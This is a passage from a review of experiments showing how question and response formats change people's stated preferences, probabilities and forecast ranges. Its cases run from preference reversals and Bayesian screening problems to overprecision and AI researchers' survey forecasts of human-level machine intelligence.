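Error accounts fairly well for the reversals that remain when people price in probabilities, but it predicts less than half of the usual reversals when they price in cash. People reversed less often when pricing in probabilities, but their answers were not more rational. They were usually more likely than when pricing in cash to value a bet above another that offered the same prize at better odds.

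Much of the older evidence is weaker than it looked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and valuations can differ even if preferences are stable and errors are equally likely in either direction. Suppose everyone values a bet at $8 and can have $9 instead. If errors in stated values have a standard deviation of about $1, 84% of people will state a value below $9. If choices are noisier, with a standard deviation of $4, only 60% will take the $9. In the data the paper analyzed, choices were about twice as variable as valuations.

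Under O'Donoghue and colleagues' strongest assumptions about errors and tastes, stable preferences require only that the choice and valuation percentages fall on the same side of 50%. They could reject stable preferences in just 20% of 323 earlier experiments, most of which provide only overall percentages. In newer data that linked each person's choices and valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The direction of the differences varied, with choices more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

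This does not overturn the classic result, because the newer data came from lists of choices, which resemble a straight choice more than naming a price does, and the test assumes bell-shaped distributions that the data do not quite fit. Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment is also hard to explain by noise of this kind. Of their 184 participants, 78% mostly chose the likely-win bet but only 14% priced it higher. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that with stable preferences and symmetric errors, this gap cannot exceed 50 percentage points, however people's tastes vary, but here it is 64. So noise can account for some reversals, and perhaps for most in many experiments, but people still overprice bets with large prizes when they have to name a sum of money.

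### Constructed preferences and what to do about them

Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while answering. If they instead had a stable value for every bet and only inflated it when naming a price, a person who is cautious in one format should usually be cautious in another. Collins and James estimated each person's caution separately from cash prices, probability prices and choices, and found no relationship between the estimates (correlations from −0.16 to −0.03). People who were erratic in one format did tend to be erratic in the others, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.64.

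That favors construction, though the evidence is mixed. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate a correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4 between the preferences behind choices and those behind valuations in the middle half of their groups. Perhaps people start with a rough preference and the format affects how they fill in the rest. Composto, Duncan and colleagues review one theory of how this happens, which emphasizes attention and memory, in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*.

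How to fix the disagreement depends on its cause. If answers are merely noisy, we should ask several times and average the answers. Averaging makes each format more reliable, but it will not always make the formats agree, since Loomes and Pogrebna's 117 reversals remained after they took the median of four prices.

If the scale distorts the answer, we should change the scale or infer values from choices. Inferring them as thoroughly as Loomes and Pogrebna did takes too long for most surveys. They discuss a quicker method, a list of choices between a bet and rising sums of money, but the range of sums on the list can affect the answers. Asking each person about a single sum is another option, but it would take 909 people to replace 101 who answered 36 questions each, and it would show the group's typical value but not each person's.

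If people construct their preferences, there may be no existing value for a better scale to measure. It would then make more sense to help them form a view before recording it, for instance by asking in two formats, showing them where their answers conflict and letting them think again. Lichtenstein's interviews did roughly this, but she argued against the reversals, so it is hard to know whether students who changed an answer had worked out what they preferred or had just given in.

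## Experiments on the probability of a single event

The format of a question changes people's answers even when it asks only how likely an event is, so that money and attitudes to risk play no part.

### Four ways to ask how deadly an illness is

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked 158 people about 20 illnesses and accidents. Each person answered in one of four formats. For influenza, the questions were roughly these:

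- Of every 100,000 people with influenza, how many die of it in a year?
- Some 80 million people had influenza last year. How many died of it?
- For each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- Influenza kills 5,000 people in a normal year. How many have it and survive?

Asking for survivors per death is the same as asking for the odds against dying. All four answers can be converted to a single scale. For example, 999 survivors per death means one death in 1,000 cases, or 100 in 100,000. The table shows the converted answers as geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values.

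| Deaths per 100,000 cases | Asked for deaths per 100,000 | Asked for number of deaths | Asked for survivors per death | Asked for number of survivors | Health statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 | 2,500 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |

People overestimated the deadliness of diabetes by a factor of seven in one format and underestimated it by a factor of 15 in another. But they ranked the 20 causes similarly in every format, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. A researcher could therefore have used any of the four questions to learn which illnesses people think are deadliest, but the choice of question could have determined whether the researcher concluded that people exaggerate the dangers.

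People did worst with the odds format, seemingly because they gave numbers in the hundreds or thousands almost regardless of the illness. Their average answers, converted back, were about 620 survivors per death for cancer and 3,800 for influenza, when the correct answers were 1.8 and 16,000. The doctor may have the same problem with the odds form. A later survey about human extinction found an even larger gap between answers given as percentages and as odds.

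But people can learn an unfamiliar scale. In another experiment, Fischhoff and MacGregor told people the correct answers after they made their estimates, then asked them without warning about an hour later to recall those answers. Initial estimates in the odds format were typically wrong by a factor of 10.5, compared with 3 to 6 in the other formats. Answers recalled in the odds format were wrong by a factor of 2.6, about the same as in the other formats. This fits the idea that the format distorts a fairly stable belief, at least about which illnesses are worse than others.

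### The numbers printed on the scale

Even two percentage scales can produce very different answers. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan asked 191 people, mostly students, to read 32 descriptions of imaginary psychiatric patients and judge the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. Half used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other half used a scale with extra options at the low end, including 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and a single option for everything above 40%.

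The average probability was 44% on the ordinary scale and 12% on the scale with small options. The second scale grouped all answers above 40% together, which may have lowered its average somewhat, but two-thirds of the answers on it were 10% or less, compared with 11% of the answers on the ordinary scale. The two groups ranked the patients almost identically (a correlation of 0.95).

People also judged whether each patient was dangerous. The typical person began to say yes at a probability of 60% on the ordinary scale and 20% on the other. Both points are about 60% of the way along the printed scale, which suggests that people were marking a position from "safe" to "dangerous" and paying little attention to the numbers. The choice of scale affected these yes-or-no judgments much less than it affected the probabilities, with people calling 37% of patients dangerous in one group and 31% in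 the other. If a law allowed doctors to detain anyone with a risk above 30%, the number of patients it covered would depend heavily on which form the doctors filled in.

Slovic and Monahan found that forensic clinicians also gave lower estimates of a patient's risk of violence when the response scale had more small options. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) replicated this with summaries of real cases. Neither training the clinicians nor asking for frequencies (such as 10 out of 100) instead of percentages removed the effect. Clinicians gave lower estimates as frequencies than as percentages, but they considered a patient riskier when told the risk was 10 out of 100 than when told it was 10%.

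The same researchers also gave clinicians another expert's estimate and asked whether they would discharge the patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of being violent, 21% refused. *Communicating Violence Risk*, which describes a later survey of clinical psychologists, attributes the difference to frequencies being easier to visualize. This comparison concerns communication more than elicitation, because the format changed what the clinicians read and they were not asked for a probability of their own.

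### A screening problem worked both ways

Frequencies have worked better when people have to combine several probabilities. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) used a problem about breast cancer screening. A 40-year-old woman who attends screening has a 1% chance of having breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80% if she has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

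Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, divides the chance of having cancer and testing positive by the total chance of testing positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103, or about 7.8%.

Most people guess far too high. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a report that 95 of 100 physicians estimated the answer to a similar problem at 70% to 80%, which is roughly the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive.

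In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. These counts are natural frequencies. They come from dividing one group step by step, so the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is, and nobody has to multiply by its rate again.

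Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, each in two versions a week apart. They counted a problem as solved only if the answer was exactly right and the student's written work showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. When the problems supplied only the two numbers needed for the final division, students solved 28% and 50%, respectively.

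Percentages of a group don't help the way counts do. In a second study, 15 students solved problems that used either chances for one person ("the probability is 1%") or shares of a group ("1% of women"). They got 66 of 540 right with the first wording and 60 of 540 with the second. Counts therefore help because they leave less arithmetic to do, rather than because they describe a group.

Experts also benefit. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians given frequencies answered correctly 46% of the time, and in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students' success rate rose from 7% to 45%. The average benefit is smaller. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*,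 Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many people who failed with natural frequencies had converted the counts back into percentages, the form they knew from school.

Most of these experiments also change the question, from "what is the probability" to "how many of these women." Weber and colleagues note that several experiments found a smaller benefit when the question did not match the information, but that few have tested such mismatches directly. It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the response format.

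### Why natural frequencies help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offered an evolutionary explanation. They argued that the mind should handle counts better than percentages, because for most of human history people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages became common only in the 19th century. Supporters of the rival nested-sets account think counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which. If so, any presentation that shows the eight women as part of the 103 should work about as well.

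Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review much of the evidence. In one experiment they describe, medical students given a diagram of how the groups overlapped solved 73% of problems with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies. In another, students trained with the language of chance improved as much as students trained with frequencies. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* tested a different question, the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. People given probabilities did better than people given frequencies in three of five layouts, because those layouts already displayed the answer as a probability, while the frequency versions required finding and combining two counts.

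These results are what one would expect if the number of steps matters most, and they are hard to reconcile with a special ability to process counts. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* argues for this explanation and adds that people also do better when the question is in the same form as the data. Individual differences also support it. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found among 342 students that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* (2014), a tendency to think analytically predicted success with both formats.

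The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that their 1995 paper already included simpler arithmetic and clearer sets, and the nested-sets camp accepts that natural frequencies provide both. They still disagree mostly about the evolutionary explanation. The more important limitation for eliciting credences is that all of these problems supply the numbers, and imagining 1,000 patients won't tell a doctor how common a disease is if the doctor has no idea to begin with.

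### Splitting one answer into several

Whoever asks for a probability must first decide which possibilities to list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had seven branches: the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, vandalism and "all other problems." People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

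People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems." Another group saw a diagram without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches. The full-diagram group had given those three branches a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have received about 47%, but it received 14%. A third group saw a diagram that instead left out the battery, fuel system and engine, and they put 23% under "all other problems" when it should have been 61%. Experienced car mechanics also overlooked what the diagram left out. They attributed 22% of failures to causes other than the battery, fuel system and engine when the diagram lumped those causes together, and 44% when it listed them separately.

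Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler turned this into a general model in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting a description into parts brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole.

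When there are two possibilities, the answers must add up to 100% because P(A, B) and P(B, A) have the same denominator, but with three or more the total can exceed 100%. Suppose three teams are in a tournament and each has a support of 2. If people considered each team's two rivals separately, the rivals would have a combined support of 4 and each team would get 2/6, or 33%. But people may think of less when they consider "one of the other teams wins" as a single possibility, and its support may be only 3. Each team then gets 2/5, or 40%, and the total is 120%.

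Tversky and Koehler found that students gave natural causes of death a higher total probability when they judged the causes separately. One group gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Another group gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors about one patient's prognosis. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in the hospital to survival for more than ten years, and the four average estimates totaled 164%. When there are only two possibilities, the total is usually close to 100%.

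Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking*, found that naming unusual examples of a category can make it seem less likely. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, though the two mean the same thing. This contradicts support theory, which predicts that splitting a category into examples never lowers its judged probability. Weak examples apparently draw people's attention away from better ones.

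Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by assigning equal probability to every listed option and then adjust too little for what they know. They called the result partition dependence. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 10% chance, and their answer gives 70% weight to that belief and 30% to the equal starting probability. They will answer 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22% if the question lists two options, and 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13% if it lists five. Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

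Dividing the probability equally among the branches can't fully explain the car experiment, though. Someone who did this, ignoring everything they knew about cars, would give four of the seven branches in the full diagram a total of 57% and "all other problems" in a four-branch diagram 25%, a drop of 32 percentage points. The actual drops were 33 and 38 points, so people must also have forgotten some of the causes that the shorter diagram left out.

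### When 50% means "I don't know"

When people can write in any percentage, their answers tend to spike at exactly 50%, even for events that are plainly rare. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2002) argue in *What Number Is "Fifty-Fifty"?* that many of these people mean they have no idea, as "fifty-fifty" can in everyday speech, and are not reporting a probability. The spike shrinks if people mark their answer on a printed scale from 0 to 100%, perhaps because they then think less about the phrase and more about the number.

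The spike at 50% can greatly distort an average. If 80 people give an average of 10% and another 20 write 50% because they don't know, the group's average rises to 18%. A median is safer. Deleting every 50% would also remove the answers of people who meant it. The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked some people who answered 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure. Asking for a range would also let people show their uncertainty, although they usually make their ranges too narrow.

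### What people mean by "likely"

Many people would rather call an event likely or possible than give a number. In 1951, an American intelligence report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who helped write it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds this meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favor, much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their odds implied probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

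Official definitions haven't settled what probability words mean. "Likely" means 55 to 80% in American intelligence reports and 66 to 100% in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Budescu and colleagues have found in several experiments that ordinary readers place the IPCC's terms closer to 50% than it intends, even with the definitions at hand. Readers do better when the numbers appear next to the words. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common. A chart that converts words into percentages can therefore be right on average and still misrepresent what a particular person meant.

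### What random error can explain

Random noise could produce several of these effects, even though they look like flaws in reasoning. In the model of Costello and Watts, people misread each remembered case with probability d, which pulls their average report toward 50%. The errors cancel for an event and its opposite, so the two reports add up to 100% on average. When the outcomes are divided into n possibilities, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d, which is more than 1 (100%) if there are three or more. Random error therefore predicts the same pattern as support theory, even if people think of every possibility.

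This explanation also fits some of the numbers. If d is the error rate, splitting natural deaths into three causes should add 2d to the total. It added 15 percentage points, so d would be 7.5%. The doctors' total of 164% is harder to explain, because it requires an error rate of 32%. The average estimate for any outcome would then be at least 32%, even if every doctor thought that outcome impossible.

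Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same averages from a more sensible process. In their model, people recall a few cases and then move their answer toward 50% because they know a small sample can mislead. Someone who recalls five cases without the event might answer (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%, instead of zero. This correction is reasonable when evidence is thin, but it leads people to overestimate the probability of rare events.

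Noise can also account for part of partition dependence. If people overestimate every small branch and then scale their answers down to add up to 100%, their answers move toward equal shares. But in the car experiment, this effect can't exceed the 32 points calculated above. Noise also doesn't explain why naming pneumonia and cirrhosis lowers the estimate for all diseases, or why so many answers are exactly 50% rather than near it.

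A pull toward 50% explains the effects of scale choice least well. It can't explain why people who gave survivors per death made cancer seem more than 200 times less deadly than it was, and it can't move a low probability past 50%. Slovic and Monahan report that people put one imaginary patient's risk at an average of 13% on the scale with small options and 51% on the ordinary one. If the true belief was 13% or lower, even completely random answers on the ordinary scale would have averaged only 50%.

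## Experiments on ranges for unknown quantities

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as next year's interest rate, rather than a single event. A belief about a quantity covers many possible values, some more likely than others, and there are two main methods of eliciting it. In the fixed-probability method, people are given a probability and state a value, while in the fixed-value method they are given a value and state a probability.

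Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked people in two ways how many Russian rubles a US dollar would be worth on May 31, 2024. In the fixed-probability version, people saw five percentages and wrote an exchange rate next to each. Next to 5%, they wrote the rate that they thought the dollar had a 5% chance of closing at or below. In the fixed-value version, they divided 100% among five brackets, from "less than 80" to 95 or more. Someone who saw a 5% chance of a rate below 80 should have written 80 next to 5% in the first version and 5% next to "less than 80" in the second.

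The values that people write next to 5% and 95% are the ends of a 90% range, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. Haran, in a dissertation on the subject, says such ranges usually contain it about 50% of the time, and most experiments find a rate between 30% and 60%. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) report in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that even when people say they are certain of a range, it often contains the answer only about 40% of the time. Giving ranges that are too narrow for the confidence claimed is called overprecision.

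### Fixed values against fixed probabilities

Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, report that Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared the two methods in 1978 and found better calibration with fixed values. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, also found a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values. Answers given with that method were more accurate and less likely to contradict each other, as when someone gives "under 90" a lower probability than "under 80." The method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

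Fixed probabilities did better, however, at identifying who forecasts well. Zhu and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast in both formats over several surveys. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values, even though some people were confused by fixed probabilities and wrote their five values in the wrong order. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because most people who answer in brackets get similar scores when an outcome is unsurprising, which makes it hard to tell the best forecasters from the rest. Neither kind of evidence settles which method to use in, say, a survey asking AI researchers when machines will overtake people, where the two methods have produced different dates.

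### Calibrated in one format and overconfident in another

The contrast is sharper between judging a statement and producing a range. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson showed in 1999 that calibration depends on the question format, which they called format dependence. In Hansson and colleagues' summary of this and later work, people are fairly realistic when they judge the probability that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, but extremely overconfident when they use the same knowledge to give the smallest range that they are 90% sure contains the population. Two researchers who each used only one of these formats would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well people judge the extent of their own knowledge.

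Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people were somewhat less overconfident when they gave the two bounds of a range separately than when they gave the whole range at once. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on either side, so the lower bound is a number that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding, and the upper bound is a number that it has a 90% chance of falling below. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that thinking about two numbers brings more evidence to mind.

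Soll and Klayman also considered random error. If someone's ranges are the right width on average but vary, the too-narrow ranges lose more hits than the too-wide ones gain, because widening an already wide range adds few likely values. Random error can produce some overconfidence this way, but Soll and Klayman found that most of the overconfidence came from ranges that were consistently too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

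### How a few remembered cases produce a narrow range

Hansson and colleagues explain format dependence with a model called naive sampling. To estimate Burma's population, someone might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. If asked for a range that is certain to contain the answer, they go from the smallest of the four to the largest. If asked how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, they answer with the share of the four countries whose populations fall in that range. In this model, people recall cases without bias, and their only mistake is to treat the four countries as if they showed the full variety of Asian countries.

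This mistake has very different effects in the two formats. Suppose that the four cases and the true answer are five random draws from the same population. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the answer has a 1/5 chance of being above the other four, and likewise a 1/5 chance of being below them. The chance that it falls within their range is

1 − 1/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, or 60%.

With n cases, the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

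| Cases recalled | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that their range contains the answer | 50% | 60% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 90% |

A person who claimed to be certain would need to recall 19 cases to be right even 90% of the time. Narrower ranges also contain the answer less often than they should. Hansson and colleagues calculate that the middle half of a sample of four, which should contain the answer 50% of the time, would contain it 39% of the time if the sample were centered correctly. Small samples are usually off-center, which lowers the figure to 34%.

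Now suppose somebody else sets a range that contains 60% of all Asian countries. Each country that comes to mind has a 60% chance of being inside it, so the expected share among four countries is also 60%. One person's answer can be far off, since four cases allow only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, but the errors cancel on average. This works only if the range wasn't based on the same four countries. People who set a range using four countries and then judge it by recalling the same four will find them all inside and say 100%.

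The model also complicates Soll and Klayman's explanation, because it implies that a second search of memory helps only if people pool what they find. If people recalled four cases for the lower bound and four new ones for the upper bound, the answer would still have a 1/5 chance of falling beyond each bound, so the range would contain it about 60% of the time. If they used the range of all eight cases, it would contain the answer 78% of the time.

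### Judging a range instead of producing one

Hansson and colleagues tested the model on 40 students. Twenty of them gave ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Each of the other 20 saw the ranges produced by one member of the first group and judged the probability that each range contained the true population. On average, the judges overestimated how often the ranges were correct by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the producers did. When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

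The model had predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges. Hansson and colleagues suggest that judges and producers may have recalled some of the same countries, which would make the ranges seem more likely to be correct than they were. In two later experiments, reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), judging ready-made ranges almost eliminated overconfidence. Winman, Hansson and Juslin also used these judgments to obtain ranges at a chosen confidence level. People judge successive ranges until their judged probability matches the level requested. For example, someone who assigns a range a probability of 70% when the researcher needs 90% next judges a wider range.

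The four-step question of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) applies a similar idea to expert surveys. It asks for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and then the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth. Experts never have to fit a range to a percentage someone else chose, and the researcher can convert the ranges to a common confidence level afterward. If an expert is 60% sure of a range that extends 30 units above the best guess, an 80% range would extend 30 × 80/60 = 40 units above it. In three studies of specialists in infectious disease and marine life, 80% ranges obtained with this question contained the true value 68% of the time, which is much better than usual but still 12 points short. Under naive sampling, one reason for the shortfall is that the experts were judging ranges they had set themselves, probably with some of the same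 cases in mind.

Another possibility is that people don't take "90%" literally. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern cite an experiment in which people estimated, on average, that six out of ten of their own 90% ranges were correct. People may prefer a narrow range because a very wide one, though more likely to be right, would tell the listener little. But they don't ignore the percentage, since Hansson and colleagues' students gave wider ranges when they had to be more confident. Naive sampling could also explain the estimate of six out of ten, if people recall new cases when they look back at their ranges. Under either explanation, researchers should ask people how many of their ranges they think are correct, because if half are, six out of ten is a much closer estimate than 90%.

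### Spreading probability over every possible value

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the full range of possible values into bins and asked people to give each bin a probability, with a total of 100%. For example, someone might put 8% on 41–50, 23% on 51–60, 48% on 61–70 and 21% on 71–80. Cutting 5% from each end of this distribution leaves a 90% range of roughly 47 to 78. In three experiments, this method significantly reduced overprecision and in some cases eliminated it. The ranges were wider than those people gave directly and contained the answer more often.

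But wider ranges do not necessarily mean people are less confident. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, point out that people may feel obliged to put some probability in every bin, even for outcomes they consider impossible. Partition dependence, the pull toward equal shares, would have the same effect. If someone's response gives 30% weight to an equal split and 70% to what they believe, they will put a total of 15% in four of eight bins even when they are certain the answer lies in the other four.

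Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one of their ten experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some filled in eight bins, some gave a 90% range, and the rest did neither. Afterward, all of them rated their confidence that the prediction was within five points of the actual score, estimated the probability that it was, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet that could pay 40 cents.

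Hu and Simmons expected the bins to reduce confidence, but across the ten experiments, filling them in sometimes made no difference and usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The football experiment showed that range width is a poor measure of confidence. Width had almost no relationship with willingness to bet (a correlation of −0.05 for ranges people gave directly and −0.11 for ranges from bins), while ratings and stated probabilities had a modest one (0.28). Bins may still help when the only goal is ranges that contain the answer more often, but they are less suitable when the forecaster will also make the decision, because filling them in can make the forecaster more sure of a wrong guess.

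### Prompts to think again

Decision analysts often try to widen ranges by challenging people's first answers. Ferretti and colleagues tested two such challenges on 110 students in Turin, who answered questions such as the area of Italy. The students first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible. Some then had to say whether they could think of an explanation for a lower or higher answer. Others considered imaginary bets that would win them €1 if the answer was within a bound and lose them €100 if it was beyond it. Such a bet is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 101, so anyone certain of the bound should accept. Students who thought of an explanation or refused a bet had to widen their range.

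They did so for about a third of their answers, but this hardly helped. The true value fell outside the 90% ranges half the time, rather than the expected tenth. Ferretti and colleagues had also excluded 107 answers in which the whole range was too high or too low by more than a factor of three. Counting those as misses raises the miss rate to about 56%. Fixed-value questions gave only slightly fewer misses than fixed-probability questions, a much smaller advantage than in 1978. The advantage was probably smaller because the fixed values came from the lowest and highest numbers each student had already given.

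The students also considered which side of their middle estimate they would rather bet on. The true value was supposed to be equally likely to fall on either side, so they should have had no preference, but in 48% of cases they had one and had to revise the estimate. When students had given the middle estimate directly, 106 revisions moved it toward the true value and 57 moved it away. When Ferretti and colleagues had inferred it from the students' fixed-value answers, 95 revisions moved it closer and 96 moved it away.

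If people cannot widen their own ranges enough, researchers could multiply every range by a fixed factor. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any purely mathematical correction will work consistently. The right factor would vary, because people's ranges are much too narrow on some topics and only slightly too narrow on others. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* reports two experiments in which automatically stretching people's initial ranges, then asking them about the wider range, helped more than bets or requests for explanations, which again did little. Stretching helped especially with fixed-value questions. Naive sampling would predict this benefit, because people then have to judge values beyond the few cases that first came to mind.

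## Surveys in which the format changed the forecast

In a series of surveys, the date by which AI researchers expected human-level machines shifted by 17 years depending on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the series since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants who had recently published in leading AI venues.

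One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the 1,714 researchers who got this question, about half, picked at random, gave the number of years until the chance that it would exist reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

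In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that a 50% chance was 17 years away (2040) for the researchers who gave years and 34 years away (2057) for those who gave probabilities. The survey's most quoted date, 2047, comes from fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging all the curves, so it depends partly on how many people got each format.

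Because the formats were assigned at random, the gap can't come from one group being more enthusiastic about AI than the other. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a gap in the same direction, so it isn't a fluke either. The respondents were specialists answering questions about their own field, whereas most laboratory studies ask students about populations or causes of death. But each researcher saw only one format, so the survey doesn't show how many would have contradicted themselves if asked in both.

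Changes in the forecasts from one survey to the next are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that this is why the questions stay almost identical. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, and a year later even the format that produces later dates gave 34. The newest survey is from 2024, and the subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the phrase "sooner than we thought."

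### Why the two formats disagree

Random error in the probabilities is not a good explanation. The answers from researchers who gave years suggest that about half of the field thinks there is at least a 50% chance within 20 years. Noise pulls probabilities toward 50%, so about half of the probabilities for 20 years should still have been 50% or more. But their median was 30%, according to a reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

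Anchoring might explain the difference. People asked to name a year may start from the present and not move far enough ahead, which would make their dates too early. The survey didn't test this, and in a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate.

Asking for the year in which an event reaches a fixed probability also gives respondents no way to answer "never." Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task can't honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will ever have experiences of its own, mentions this as a possible reason for early dates in that format. But its two formats gave nearly the same results at low probabilities. AI researchers who gave probabilities put the chance at a median of 1% in 2024 and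 25% by 2034. A straight line between those medians reaches 10% in about 2028, and the researchers who gave years expected the chance to reach 10% in 2030.

In the AI Impacts survey, the median number of years until a 90% chance that machines could do every occupation was 100, but the mean was about a million. A few enormous answers must have produced that mean, and the people who gave them seem to have been using them to say "never."

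### Every task and every occupation

The question about occupations produced much later dates than the one about tasks. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but only by 2116 that they could do every occupation. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

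The table shows the median answers in 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

| What respondents were asked for | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

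The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both answer formats, so the format can't be its cause. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, and they list several other differences between the questions.

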